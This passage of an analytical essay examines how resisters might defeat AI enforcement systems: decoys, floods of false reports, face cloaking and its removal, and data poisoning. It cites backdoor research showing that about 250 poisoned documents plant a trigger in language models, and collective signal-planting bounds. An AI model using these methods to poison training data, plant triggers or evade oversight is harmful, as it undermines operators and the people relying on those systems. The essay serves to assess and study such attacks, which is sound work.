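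London had a similar campaign against the cameras that enforce its low-emission zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles. Opponents damaged or stole hundreds of cameras around the time the zone expanded in August 2023, but Transport for London continued to report that more than nine in ten vehicles met the emissions standard. One likely reason is that most vehicles already complied, and people who had replaced their cars would not go back to more polluting ones because a camera was broken, whereas a driver can start speeding the same day a speed camera fails. Damage to an AI enforcer will probably matter most when people can change their behaviour quickly and easily, such as when they decide whether to join a march.

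### Machines that stop for people

Robots on a street are within reach of the people they are meant to control. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Developers had designed the cars to stop when something was wrong, which is usually the right choice for a car carrying passengers. But with this design, a cheap object could keep an expensive machine out of service until a person came to help.

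A patrol robot would face the same problem. If it stops whenever someone obstructs it, a few marchers can hold it in place without damaging it. A less cautious robot is harder to stop but more likely to injure people, including bystanders and children. A company worried about lawsuits would probably choose the more cautious robot, while a dictator might prefer to risk the injuries. Results from commercial robots may therefore overstate how easily a crowd could stop a machine built for repression.

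During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several driverless taxis, and their operator, Waymo, suspended service in part of the city. The suspension took many more cars off those streets than the fires did. The assessor should therefore ask how many machines a crowd would have to damage before the operator withdrew the rest to protect them. A government trying to clear an avenue would presumably tolerate more losses than a taxi company.

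### What to measure

The cost of an attack has to include what the operator loses while the machine is out of action. According to The Drive, repairing a French camera cost from a few hundred dollars for minor vandalism to $114,000 for one that had burned out completely. Camera maintenance cost €57.5 million in 2019, about €13 million more than planned. The state's road traffic account received €304 million in camera fines instead of the expected €510 million. That €206 million shortfall was about sixteen times the maintenance overrun, although delays in installing new cameras and in using privately driven camera cars also contributed to it.

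The attacker's costs include the risk of punishment. Suppose someone spends $20 to destroy a $114,000 camera. The operator loses 5,700 times what the attacker spends. If the attacker also faces a 2% chance of a penalty they would pay $20,000 to avoid, their expected cost is $420 and the ratio falls to about 270. Arresting vandals can lower the ratio more than building a cheaper camera, but it requires police or another enforcer that still works.

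Lost coverage also lowers the identification rates from earlier sections. The organiser who would get past three working cameras unidentified about once in 750 attempts would do so about once in 16 if each camera had only a 68% chance of working, as in France in March 2019. Concentrated damage is worse still, because marchers who disable all three cameras on the avenue leave no coverage there, even if 99.9% of the country's cameras are working.

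The relevant measurements depend on what the authorities want the system to do:

| Measure | Clearing the avenue that day | Fining marchers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage lost | Share of the avenue out of view or reach, minute by minute | Share of marchers whom no working camera could identify anywhere on their route |
| Time to restore | Minutes until another machine takes over | Days until repair, and whether marchers know where the gap is |
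| Cost ratio | Machines and staff tied up for each person obstructing them | Repairs and lost enforcement for each attack, including the attacker's risk of arrest |
| Response to failure | Whether the machine stops, continues or endangers people | Whether the system reports the gap or counts it as an absence of offences |

A three-day repair is no better than a three-month one for clearing the avenue, but it may be fast enough for fining people if the next march is a week away.

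The assessor should also record how each machine fails. A drone that lands when it loses its link fails safe, because it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it also stops enforcing. A camera that keeps sending an old picture fails silently, and its operator may not find out until the march is over. A robot that signals for help can recover if a technician is free. If each call takes a technician 20 minutes, ten technicians can handle 30 calls an hour. If marchers obstruct 50 robots an hour, the queue grows by 20 an hour, even if every robot signals correctly.

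The test should disable several machines at once, in the places that matter most to the marchers, because jamming one drone or blocking one camera can't reveal this limit. Testers should use only the repair crews and spare machines that the authorities would have on the day.

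## Testing against decoys and false reports

When marchers obstruct more robots than the technicians can free, the robots wait in a queue. Alerts can pile up in the same way. An AI enforcer may recognise nearly every wanted person who passes and still lead the police to few of them, because it has also flagged thousands of other people and nobody has time to check them all.

### What a flood does to precision

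Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how often the system recognises wanted people, how often it flags anyone else, and the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are wanted:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of wanted people the system identifies and *f* the false alarm rate.

Suppose a million people pass a city's cameras in a day, and 1,000 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The police can follow up 1,000 alerts, which they choose at random. On an ordinary day the system performs as it did in the British police trial, identifying 89% of the watchlisted people who pass, with a false alarm rate of 0.017%. Resisters then find a way to raise the false alarm rate to 1%.

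| | Ordinary day | Flooded day |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 890 | 890 |
| False alerts | 170 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 84% | 8% |
| Wanted people the police reach | 840 | 82 |

The system identifies 89% of wanted people on both days, so a test that counted only misses would show no difference between them. To get the same result by hiding, all 1,000 wanted people would need a disguise that cut identification to about 8%. The line-patterned snood cut it only to 20% for white wearers, on a list of 3,000.

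People who aren't on the watchlist can flood the system with false alerts. If each person causes one, reaching the 1% rate takes about 9,800 people, but 1,060 are enough to double the number of alerts, which halves the number of wanted people the police reach.

The fewer people a search targets, the more easily false alerts can outnumber correct ones. With thirty organisers among 100,000 marchers, the ordinary rates produce about 27 correct alerts and 17 false ones, a precision of 61%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1%, there are about 1,000 false alerts for the same 27 correct ones, and precision falls below 3%.

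Evasion can also cause a flood of false alarms without any decoys, because an operator who lowers the match threshold to catch masked organisers gets more of them. In Mansfield's trial, false alarms more than quadrupled. An assessor who tests masks and decoys on separate days will miss this effect.

### Shirts full of number plates

In 2019 the designer Kate Rose presented clothes printed with number plates at the hacker conference DefCon. Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars and store each plate with its time and place. Digital Trends quotes Rose as saying that the databases already held a lot of junk, including billboards and picket fences that the software had misread as plates. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports that Rose developed the patterns by trial and error on open-source reader software, and found that some fonts and fabrics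 worked better than others.

The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* describes the aim as making this kind of surveillance less effective, more expensive and harder to run without human oversight. None of these accounts gives a count of false plates in a police database. Rose describes a system that collects thousands of plates a minute, so a few shirts would hardly affect it.

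False records also differ from false alerts. A plate reader alerts the police when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles, and an invented plate printed on a shirt will rarely match. The false record still takes up space in the database and may confuse a later search.

The same problem limits HyperFace, a fabric that Harvey, the artist behind CV Dazzle, designed with the studio Hyphen-Labs in 2016. Software detects eyes and mouths in its pattern, and Harvey hoped to overwhelm face recognition with thousands of false faces. But a false face causes an alert only if it resembles someone on the watchlist. If each had the same 0.017% chance of a match as a real passer-by, 10,000 false faces would produce about two alerts. They might also slow the computers down, which would need a separate test.

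A picture of a real person is more of a problem. Rose told Tom's Guide about a Chinese system that gave a businesswoman a jaywalking ticket because her face was in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. The bus wasn't intended as a decoy, and apparently nobody looked at the picture before the ticket went out.

### Flooding a tip line

Many enforcement systems also take reports from the public, and anybody with a phone can send a false one. During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Dallas police asked people to submit video of illegal activity through an app called iWatch. Users sent clips of Korean pop groups instead, and the app went down. Narcity blames the groups' fans for the outage and reports that the police made the request at 12:48 a.m. and announced the outage at 6:26 p.m. the same day. But the police told HuffPost on the Monday evening that the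 app was working again and that the cause of the crash was "still being determined".

The following year, the campaign group Texas Right to Life opened a website for anonymous tips about illegal abortions. *'Whistleblower' Abortion Website Is NOT Run By The State Of Texas* (Ford, 2021) corrects the common belief that the state ran it. Opponents shared guides to flooding the site with false reports. Good Morning America's *Social media users mobilize to inundate tip line* reports that one TikTok user claimed to have submitted 742 reports of the governor having an abortion. Another wrote a script that submitted about 300 entries before the site blocked the computer's IP address, according to the San Antonio Current.

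The site did go offline, but for a different reason. GBH (2021) reports that its hosting company, GoDaddy, gave the group 24 hours to leave for breaking the company's terms of service. Those terms forbade collecting identifying information without consent. *Activists protesting Texas abortion law focus their ire on this website* (Ortutay and Stengle, 2021) quotes a spokeswoman for the group, who said that people could report violations in other ways and that clinics appeared to be obeying the law anyway. The law let any private citizen sue a provider for at least $10,000 per abortion, and that threat worked without the website.

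The best measurements of false reporting come from Utah. In May 2024 the state auditor's office opened an online form for complaints about a law restricting transgender people's use of bathrooms in public buildings. Within three weeks it had screened more than 12,000 complaints and found only five worth a closer look, according to the Utah State Auditor's *News Release Update for Screened HB 257 Related Complaints* (2024). Even if all five were genuine, they made up only about 0.04% of the complaints screened.

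The office still worked through the complaints despite the flood. The auditor, John Dougall, told Utah News Dispatch that most of the fakes were easy to screen out and that a few hundred looked more plausible until staff checked the facts. Nobody knows how many genuine complaints, if any, the staff threw out with the fakes. An assessor can measure this kind of error by planting realistic examples of genuine reports in a simulated flood and counting how many get through the screening.

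Dougall was also a reluctant enforcer. He said he had never asked to be a "bathroom monitor", and his office would investigate only government bodies, never an individual's bathroom use or sex. A more enthusiastic official might have pursued the few hundred plausible reports, and software would pursue whichever ones it was instructed to.

Campaigns in 2025 turned to federal tip lines, with less evidence of any effect. After the White House advertised the tip line of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in April, people filled the replies on X with calls to deport Elon Musk, the Daily Dot (2025) reports. Those replies did not tie up the phone line, and the article gives no count of false calls. A claim that ICE had paused the line because of reports about Musk had already spread in January. *ICE tip line not paused because of reports about Musk* (O'Rourke, 2025) traces that claim to a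 satirical post. There was some confusion about the line, since callers on 30 January heard a recording that the number was not accepting reports and that they should use a web form, with no reason given, according to *ICE Did NOT Announce It Was Pausing Hotline* (Schenk, 2025).

The line reportedly receives about 15,000 calls a month (Marcus, *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*). A flood at Utah's pace would add about 17,000 reports a month, slightly more than doubling the load. That would be a nuisance, but far smaller than the tenfold increase in alerts in the worked example.

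Similar campaigns targeted other federal channels. Users sent film scripts and newsletters to an Education Department portal for complaints about diversity programmes in schools (The Advocate, *Trump and Moms for Liberty open snitch line for DEI in schools*). The portal disappeared in May 2025, which the department attributed to a court order (Alabama Daily News, *'End DEI' school complaint portal launched in February now offline*, 2025). People also bombarded a government email address for reports about diversity staff, and the agency declined to comment on whether the spam had affected it (HuffPost, *Internet Spams Trump's 'DEI Truth' Tip Line With Porn, 'Simpsons' Jokes*).

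Floods of false reports get credit for shutdowns they may not have caused. A hosting company took down the Texas site, a court order explains the shutdown of the schools portal, a satirist invented the ICE pause, and the Dallas police had not established why their app failed. An assessor should see the operator's logs before counting any of these as a success for flooding.

A fake tip line diverts true reports instead of adding false ones. The comedian Ben Palmer set up a parody site that people mistook for a place to report immigrants to ICE, and published recordings of the callers. One was a teacher trying to report a pupil's parent, according to IBTimes UK's *Comedian's Fake ICE Tipline Catches a Teacher*. Raw Story's *DHS on the lookout for prankster who set up fake ICE tipline* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, sent police a nationwide "Be on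 the Lookout" alert about the site. Diverted reports never reach the enforcer, so they lower the number of correct alerts without affecting the number of false ones.

False reports can hurt resisters too. New Yorkers use social media to warn each other about immigration agents, and Documented's *When Unfounded ICE Alerts Go Viral* (2026) found that unverified posts often spread as fast as confirmed ones and caused panic. The rate of false reports also rose significantly as more people began looking out for agents. This happened without an attack on the network, and a government could presumably make it worse easily.

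### Decoys in war

Armies have long used decoys, and NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows how hard it is to measure how well they work. Serbian forces made fake artillery pieces out of logs and truck wheels, and a fake bridge out of plastic sheeting. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground afterwards had found 14 destroyed tanks, compared with the 120 claimed during the war, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed. NATO's published assessment was 93 tanks.

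Decoys explain only part of these gaps. Pilots flying high to avoid missiles also missed, and two crews could report the same tank. The Serbs had time to tow wrecks away, so investigators who found no tank in a field couldn't always tell whether one had been there.

In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing the success. There is no count of the decoys that the enemy correctly ignored in this war or the earlier one, so there is no success rate to apply to AI enforcers on a street.

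Decoys do waste an enforcer's resources, as they waste an army's. Unlike a missile fired at a wooden launcher, a police drone sent to look at a decoy can be used again, but if each trip takes ten minutes, a dozen false alarms use up two hours of flying. A decoy also has to work only until the drone has left the avenue, so tests should record how long each one occupied the system, even if an operator eventually recognised it.

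### Finding the real alerts

The worked example assumes that the police choose alerts at random, which no competent force would do. Checking an alert also takes much less work than sending someone after it. If a person needs 30 seconds to compare two photographs, checking all 10,880 alerts on the flooded day takes about 91 hours, or twelve people working eight-hour shifts. They would reject every alert triggered by a dress covered in number plates or by a pop video, but lookalike faces and plausible tips would take longer to check.

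Suppose this check keeps 90% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones. That leaves about 800 correct alerts and 500 false ones, and a force that follows up 1,000 of them reaches 616 wanted people instead of 82. The flood still reduces the number of wanted people the police reach by about a quarter, but that is far less than before. If resisters improve the fakes until half of them pass the check, the police reach only 138. The result depends much more on the quality of the fakes than on their number, which is a reason to let testers revise their decoys after seeing which ones the operator rejected.

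Ranking alerts by similarity score takes even less work, since the software has already calculated the scores. It works as long as real matches score higher than false ones. But a sharp picture of a face on the side of a bus can score higher than a living person's face half hidden by a scarf. If 1,000 decoys outscore all the real matches, a force that only has time to check the top 1,000 alerts reaches no wanted people, which is worse than choosing at random.

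The operator could also require two sensors to agree. A thermal camera would show that a printed face gives off no body heat, and a camera with a wider view would show that a number plate is attached to a person and not a car. But this makes hiding easier. The clothing that Zhu and colleagues tested would hide its wearer at most 61% of the time if an alarm from either detector were enough, but at least 64% of the time, and possibly always, if both had to raise the alarm. Changing the rule for decoys also changes how well the system copes with camouflage, so the assessor has to test both with the same setting.

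Since 2 May 2025, ICE has used a large language model supplied through Palantir to write a short English summary of each web tip and suggest a category from a fixed list, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI uses. This saves analysts reading time, but the listed outputs do not include a judgement on whether a tip is true, so a well-written false tip would also get a clear summary.

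Analysts still check the facts by searching immigration and police databases before passing on a lead, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. In June 2025, the department also promised the line more staff. In December, ICE replaced a free-text box for tips from police officers with separate fields, saying in the Federal Register that it needed more precise information to process them. ICE made the change because more officers were sending tips, not because of a flood of false ones. The fields should still make false details easier to check against records, although they also show anyone inventing a report which details to include.

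The state's remaining option is to punish people who send false reports. Knowingly giving false information to a US federal agency can already bring up to five years in prison. That threat is real for one person who sends a detailed lie, but weaker for a crowd. If 12,000 people send false reports and the state prosecutes twelve, each has a one in a thousand chance of being prosecuted. Tracing anonymous senders also takes up investigators' time, which is what the flood of reports was meant to do. A severe penalty could scare off honest informants who aren't certain of what they saw, and a ruler who relies on informants would then lose correct reports along with false ones.

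### A ruler who acts on every alert

All these replies assume that the authorities want to avoid arresting the wrong people. A ruler who doesn't care could skip the checking, detain everyone the system flags, and catch the same 890 wanted people. This is the most serious objection to flooding as a form of resistance, because false arrests least trouble the rulers whom people have most reason to resist.

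Authorities in a democracy can come close to this attitude. ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces, and the agency has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The app misidentified one woman twice during a raid, according to Tech Policy Press.

An indifferent ruler still needs enough officers to make the arrests. On the flooded day, they would have to make 10,880 instead of 1,060. Washington Examiner's *ICE arrests under Trump top 602,000, DHS says, but some are skeptical* reports that ICE, with the president's backing, was making about 1,400 arrests a day across the United States in 2026, while the White House adviser Stephen Miller was demanding 2,000. Money can raise the limit. ICE's daily figure had been nearly 1,000 in April, and IBTimes UK's *12,000 New ICE Agents in Line for Deployment* describes an $85 billion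 budget and thousands of recruits. AI enforcers could raise the limit much further if robots made the arrests.

The regime also has to hold the people it arrests. The average number in custody equals the arrests per day multiplied by the average number of days each person stays. If the authorities need a week to identify each person, they need about 7,400 places at the ordinary day's rate of 1,060 arrests and about 76,000 at the flooded day's rate of 10,880. Releasing people sooner would save space but require checking them faster, which is the work the ruler wanted to avoid. Killing them would remove the need for both the space and the checks, but it would risk turning many more people against the regime.

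Enforcers also have limited attention. In a September 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), several US senators cited a whistleblower's claim that the government had diverted hundreds of immigration fraud investigators to a search for unlawful voters based on weak evidence. The senators are political opponents of the administration. If the account is right, officials can overload their own staff with bad leads, and the fraud those staff used to investigate goes unexamined.

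The ruler could do without cells and officers by using automatic penalties, such as a fine taken directly from a bank account. Flooding could then work only by weakening deterrence, and here the objection is stronger. Deterrence depends on the gap between the risk of punishment for people who offend and the risk for people who don't. With a £500 fine for every alert, a wanted person expects to lose £445 by passing the cameras on the flooded day, and an innocent person expects to lose £5. The gap is £440, only slightly less than on an ordinary day. If the police can act on only 1,000 alerts, the gap falls to about £40. So at a 1% false alarm rate, nearly all the damage to deterrence comes from limited capacity rather than from punishing the innocent.

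Random punishment matters more when people pass the cameras every day. Over 250 working days, a law-abiding commuter with an independent 1% risk each day has a 92% chance of at least one false alert, compared with about 4% at the ordinary rate. If the penalty is prison, obeying the law then offers little protection over the year. Fines would cost the commuter an average of £1,250, so a perfect mask, worth about nine pence to an ordinary marcher, would be worth wearing to work. Acting on every alert would therefore give everyone in the city a reason to hide their faces. In practice, the risk would fall most heavily on people whose faces are prone to false alerts, since seven people accounted for all twelve false alerts in Mansfield's trial.

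Assessors should record who would have suffered for each false alert, because a flood of false alerts will probably shrink if it lands its own participants in jail. A false tip usually names somebody else, so acting on it punishes a bystander, but a decoy shirt brings the police to the person wearing it. If that person goes to jail, the ruler has punished a resister after all, and others will be more reluctant to buy the shirt.

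A ruler doesn't always need to target people precisely. The head of a chain of Texas clinics told Ortutay and Stengle that even untrue accusations would force staff to hire lawyers and travel to distant courts, and a clinic can escape that risk only by stopping abortions. A ruler could similarly clear the avenue by detaining anyone found on it. Marchers couldn't add false alerts, because everyone there would be a target. Flooding can protect the thirty organisers from a search of the crowd, but it can't stop the ruler from clearing the avenue this way.

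## Testing against poisoned data

False reports take up the time of whoever checks them when they arrive. If the operator trains the next version of the AI enforcer on them, they can also change what it flags a year later. This second effect is data poisoning, and an assessor first has to ask which data the false reports reach.

Bad training data can affect how the software treats everyone, but one marcher's pictures are a tiny share of the training set. A misleading watchlist entry protects only the person it belongs to, and the software works normally for everybody else. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, from data such as citizens' reports, location records and officers' corrections. People who dislike the result of one update can change what they contribute to the next.

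### Cloaking a face

The best-known poisoning tools alter photographs before their owners post them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described a program of that name which adds small changes, called a cloak, to a picture. The program computes the feature vector of the user's photograph *x* and picks a photograph *z* of a stranger whose vector is very different. It then searches for a change δ to the pixels that makes

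*d*(*F*(*x* + δ), *F*(*z*))

as small as possible while keeping the visible change below a limit. Here *F* is a recognition network and *d* the distance between two vectors, as before. The result still looks like the user to friends, but its vector is close to the stranger's.

Suppose a company collects the cloaked pictures and files them under the user's name. If a street camera later photographs the user at a march without a disguise, the vector for the user's face is far from the filed ones, so the software names somebody else or nobody.

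In the team's tests, cloaks prevented recognition at least 95% of the time. The researchers also gave cloaked pictures of themselves to recognition services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none then recognised their uncloaked faces. Protection stayed above 80% even when half the stored pictures were uncloaked, but this required a second, invented identity whose pictures drew matches away from the user. Shan and colleagues warned that people rarely control every picture of themselves, because friends, employers and government websites post them too.

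### The operator chooses last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that even better cloaks would not make data poisoning an effective protection. Users have to choose a cloak before they post a picture and can't change it once somebody has copied the picture, but the operator can retrain or replace the recognition software at any time. The cloak therefore has to defeat every model developed for as long as the picture can identify the user, and a photograph taken at 20 can still identify someone at 30.

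To test this, the researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity stood in for the user. The researchers cloaked all the pictures of that person that the software would store, then had the software try to recognise the person in unaltered pictures. They repeated each test with 20 different users. Besides Fawkes, they tried LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021 that computes its changes against several recognition models at once. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

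An operator who knows about the cloaking tools can adapt to them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran these public tools on other people's pictures and trained a model to produce similar vectors for the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each picture. The model's error rate was no higher for cloaked users than for the average user.

An operator who has never heard of cloaking can overcome it by waiting for newer face recognition models. The Fawkes release of July 2020 substantially raised errors only on the model it was designed against. An April 2021 update always caused errors on the model it targeted and worked on several older models, but it failed on MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey, another cloaking tool, worked on MagFace but failed on a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had retrained on faces.

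Users of the old Fawkes could not recover their protection by switching to the new one. The new cloak had defeated one model every time, but that model made errors only 6% of the time when half of a user's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new. An operator could also search only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

These results are much worse for cloaking than the original 95%. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap. Shan and colleagues considered an operator who trains a classifier to sort faces by name. In their main tests, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had the operator keep the network fixed and look for the closest stored picture, which they consider more typical of large systems. A police watchlist also works this way, so their results are the better guide for an assessor.

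The researchers tested neatly aligned portraits with only one person cloaking at a time, which may have helped the operator. But they counted only the software's top match, while police might accept a list of fifty candidates. Resisting cloaks also did not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. When the researchers ran MagFace first and used a more robust model only if MagFace's result was uncertain, the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

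They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. They warn that police might target people who cloak their pictures, but the detector would be less reliable for that than it seems. If the test contained equal numbers of cloaked and clean pictures, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean ones. If one picture in 1,000 online is cloaked, it would flag about two clean pictures for every cloaked one. It would still be useful for removing cloaked pictures from a watchlist, where discarding a few clean ones does little harm.

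A disguise worn in the street reverses the order of moves, because the police have to choose their software before the march and marchers can then choose what to wear. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore think evasion favours the person hiding, though police who store the footage can search it again later.

### Removing the protection

Operators may not need a more robust recognition model if they can clean the pictures instead. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did this to pictures protected by Glaze and NightShade, which artists use to stop image generators learning from their work. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. LightShed first checks whether someone has altered a picture. It then removes the alterations, having learned what they look like from examples made with the public tools. It detected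 99.98% of NightShade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

Removing protection from pictures may no longer require a specialised tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, and worked better than the specialised attacks they compared it with, including LightShed. More capable generators generally did better. The denoiser also removed protections that the team had designed with knowledge of it.

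Neither team tested cloaks against face recognition. The closest of Pleimling's cases was a tool that protects faces from deepfake editing, so the teams' evidence about Fawkes and LowKey is indirect. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) provides some direct evidence that Fawkes is fragile. It reports that JPEG compression and random noise clearly weakened Fawkes, and many websites compress the pictures people upload.

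Researchers continue to develop cloaks. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs one picture of a user to compute changes that work on all their pictures. These changes withstood common kinds of image processing. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a cloak trained against software that tries to restore the original face, which made the cloak harder to remove in the tests. Both improve on Fawkes. But Pleimling and colleagues point out that the person protecting a picture has only one chance, and no test can include software that somebody will write after the picture is online.

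### Planting a signal together

One person's records rarely change what a large system learns, but a group's can. In *Strategic Classification*, an authority anticipates how individuals will respond to its rule. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked instead what a group can achieve by anticipating how an organisation will train its software. They had gig workers and other platform users in mind, but the mathematics also applies to a resisting population.

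Suppose a city collects reports of gatherings through an app. Each report contains a description and the sender's own label, "threat" or "harmless", and the city trains software on them to sort later reports. A group agrees to send reports that mention green umbrellas and to label them all harmless. It hopes that the software will then sort any report mentioning green umbrellas as harmless. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal, and prove that its success *S* is at least

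*S* ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

*S* is the chance that the software gives the group's chosen label to a random ordinary report once the signal is added to it. The other terms, with invented values for the city, are:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of the training reports that come from the group | 1% (2,000 of 200,000) |
| ξ | Share of ordinary reports that already contain the signal | 0.1% (198 reports) |
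| Δ | How far the chosen label trails the most likely label among ordinary reports with the signal, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| ε | How far the software falls short of the best possible classifier, from 0 to just under 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first bracket is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, and the second is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. With 1% of the reports, the group's success is therefore at least 1 − 99 × 0.8 × 0.001, or about 92%.

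The group succeeds because its 2,000 reports outnumber the 198 ordinary ones that mention green umbrellas by about ten to one. If it sent only 200 reports, the guarantee would fall to about 20%. The guarantee would fall almost as far if green umbrellas were ten times as common in ordinary reports. A group therefore does best with a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times to assign skills to freelancers' CVs, using a set of nearly 30,000. When group members could change both the CV and its label, they achieved almost complete success by altering fewer than 100 CVs. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter a few hundred. An operator can therefore make poisoning harder, but not prevent it, by having trusted staff label the reports. The group needed fewer altered CVs when the model was better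 trained, so improving the training would not necessarily protect an AI enforcer.

A group can also try to make software ignore something, such as the district a report comes from. To do this, its members have to change labels and know how those labels are distributed across the whole population. They can estimate the distribution by pooling their own data.

A rare signal puts the people who use it at risk, because once the police notice the green umbrellas, they can delete the reports and investigate the senders. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) observe that groups may need to estimate their effect before acting because altering their data can be risky. They developed ways to estimate this effect from data the group can observe, and tested them on product evaluations. The risk is greater under a dictator, who might jail people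 for altering their data, whereas a platform might close their accounts.

Other extensions deal with groups that are less united than Hardt's. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that the result depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) treats the same problem statistically. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds noisy coordination, as when some members misunderstand the instructions. This matters for a real opposition because two movements that attached different labels to the same signal could cancel out each other's effects.

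An operator can respond with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. It was invented to protect personal data, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it also gives some resistance to poisoning. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies its effect on collective action. Stronger privacy settings make it harder for a group to succeed, so the group has to be larger. These settings also tend to make the software less accurate for everyone.

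### Two hundred and fifty documents

A group may not need to poison a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a language model. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

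The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which an ordinary passage was followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

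The researchers found the same pattern when they trained finished models further to make them comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is consistent with Hardt's bound, even though the bound depends on the group's share of the data. If a signal never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the bound guarantees success however small that share is. The bound assumes software that learns nearly perfectly, but a real network needs a minimum number of examples, which for the gibberish trigger was somewhere between 100 and 250.

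The study implies that a state that enforces rules with a language model trained on public web pages can't assume that hostile documents are too few to matter, however large the training set. The risk matters most where the model reads posts or tips, as in the system that ICE uses to summarise reports. Tests with ordinary inputs would probably miss the problem. In a related experiment, the models behaved normally without the trigger, and even with phrases that closely resembled it.

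Souly and colleagues planted narrow behaviours in text models much smaller than today's best, so their study does not imply that 250 web pages would stop a drone from detecting marchers. A planted behaviour also might not survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful product. More training on clean text gradually weakened one of the triggers they tested. The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the finished model, which is easy with a public tip form and harder with a camera.

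Image software can have planted triggers too. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a few of the photographs used to train a face recognition system. The system then identified people wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person the researchers had chosen. The attack required access to the training photographs, which marchers seldom have.

### Who controls the data

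An assessor can predict much of a poisoning test's result by asking who controls each source of data.

| Data | Who produces it | Opportunity for resisters | Operator's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, passport and custody photographs | Officials take or approve them | Small without help from an insider | Another official photograph |
| Photographs copied from websites | The public | Some for new pictures, almost none for those already copied | Older pictures, cleaning, later software |
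| Web text used to train language models | Anyone | Real, but the effect on a finished product is uncertain | Filtering and more clean training |
| Citizens' reports | Anyone with a phone | Large | Checking against records, trusted labellers |
| Location and other behavioural logs | The people under surveillance | Large if many coordinate | Older logs, which go out of date |

The first row probably decides the outcome for the thirty organisers, because if the state holds a licence photograph of each of them, it does not need their holiday pictures. Cloaking could help people missing from official databases, such as foreign visitors, or people hiding from a private company. Shan and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion pictures from the internet. Official photographs are also safer from cloaking when an official takes them at a counter than when applicants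 upload their own.

Behavioural logs give resisters a better chance because people create them through their everyday activity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how music fans could promote little-known artists by coordinating changes to their playlists. Changing one playlist has little effect, but changing many can shift a platform's recommendations. The participants are using the service normally, so the operator has no obviously false records to remove. A system that uses location records to learn which crowds are unusual might be vulnerable to the same tactic.

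The operator also can't rely on old logs as it can on old photographs, because routes, slang and habits can change within months, while a face changes little in ten years. Software trained only on records from before a campaign would therefore soon become less accurate. If the system updates continuously, a group can respond to each version in turn. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group able to observe the model after every update could steer it step by step to a result of its choice. Marchers will rarely be able to observe the model, but they may notice who gets fined.

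Insiders could also poison the data, and this threat is the one most closely tied to a ruler's dependence on other people. Somebody has to label the reports, approve the photographs and correct the system's mistakes. A clerk who would never openly refuse an order might mark a few hundred threatening reports as harmless. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data for further training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A ruler could have AI do the labelling, but would then have to make sure that nobody had poisoned that AI.

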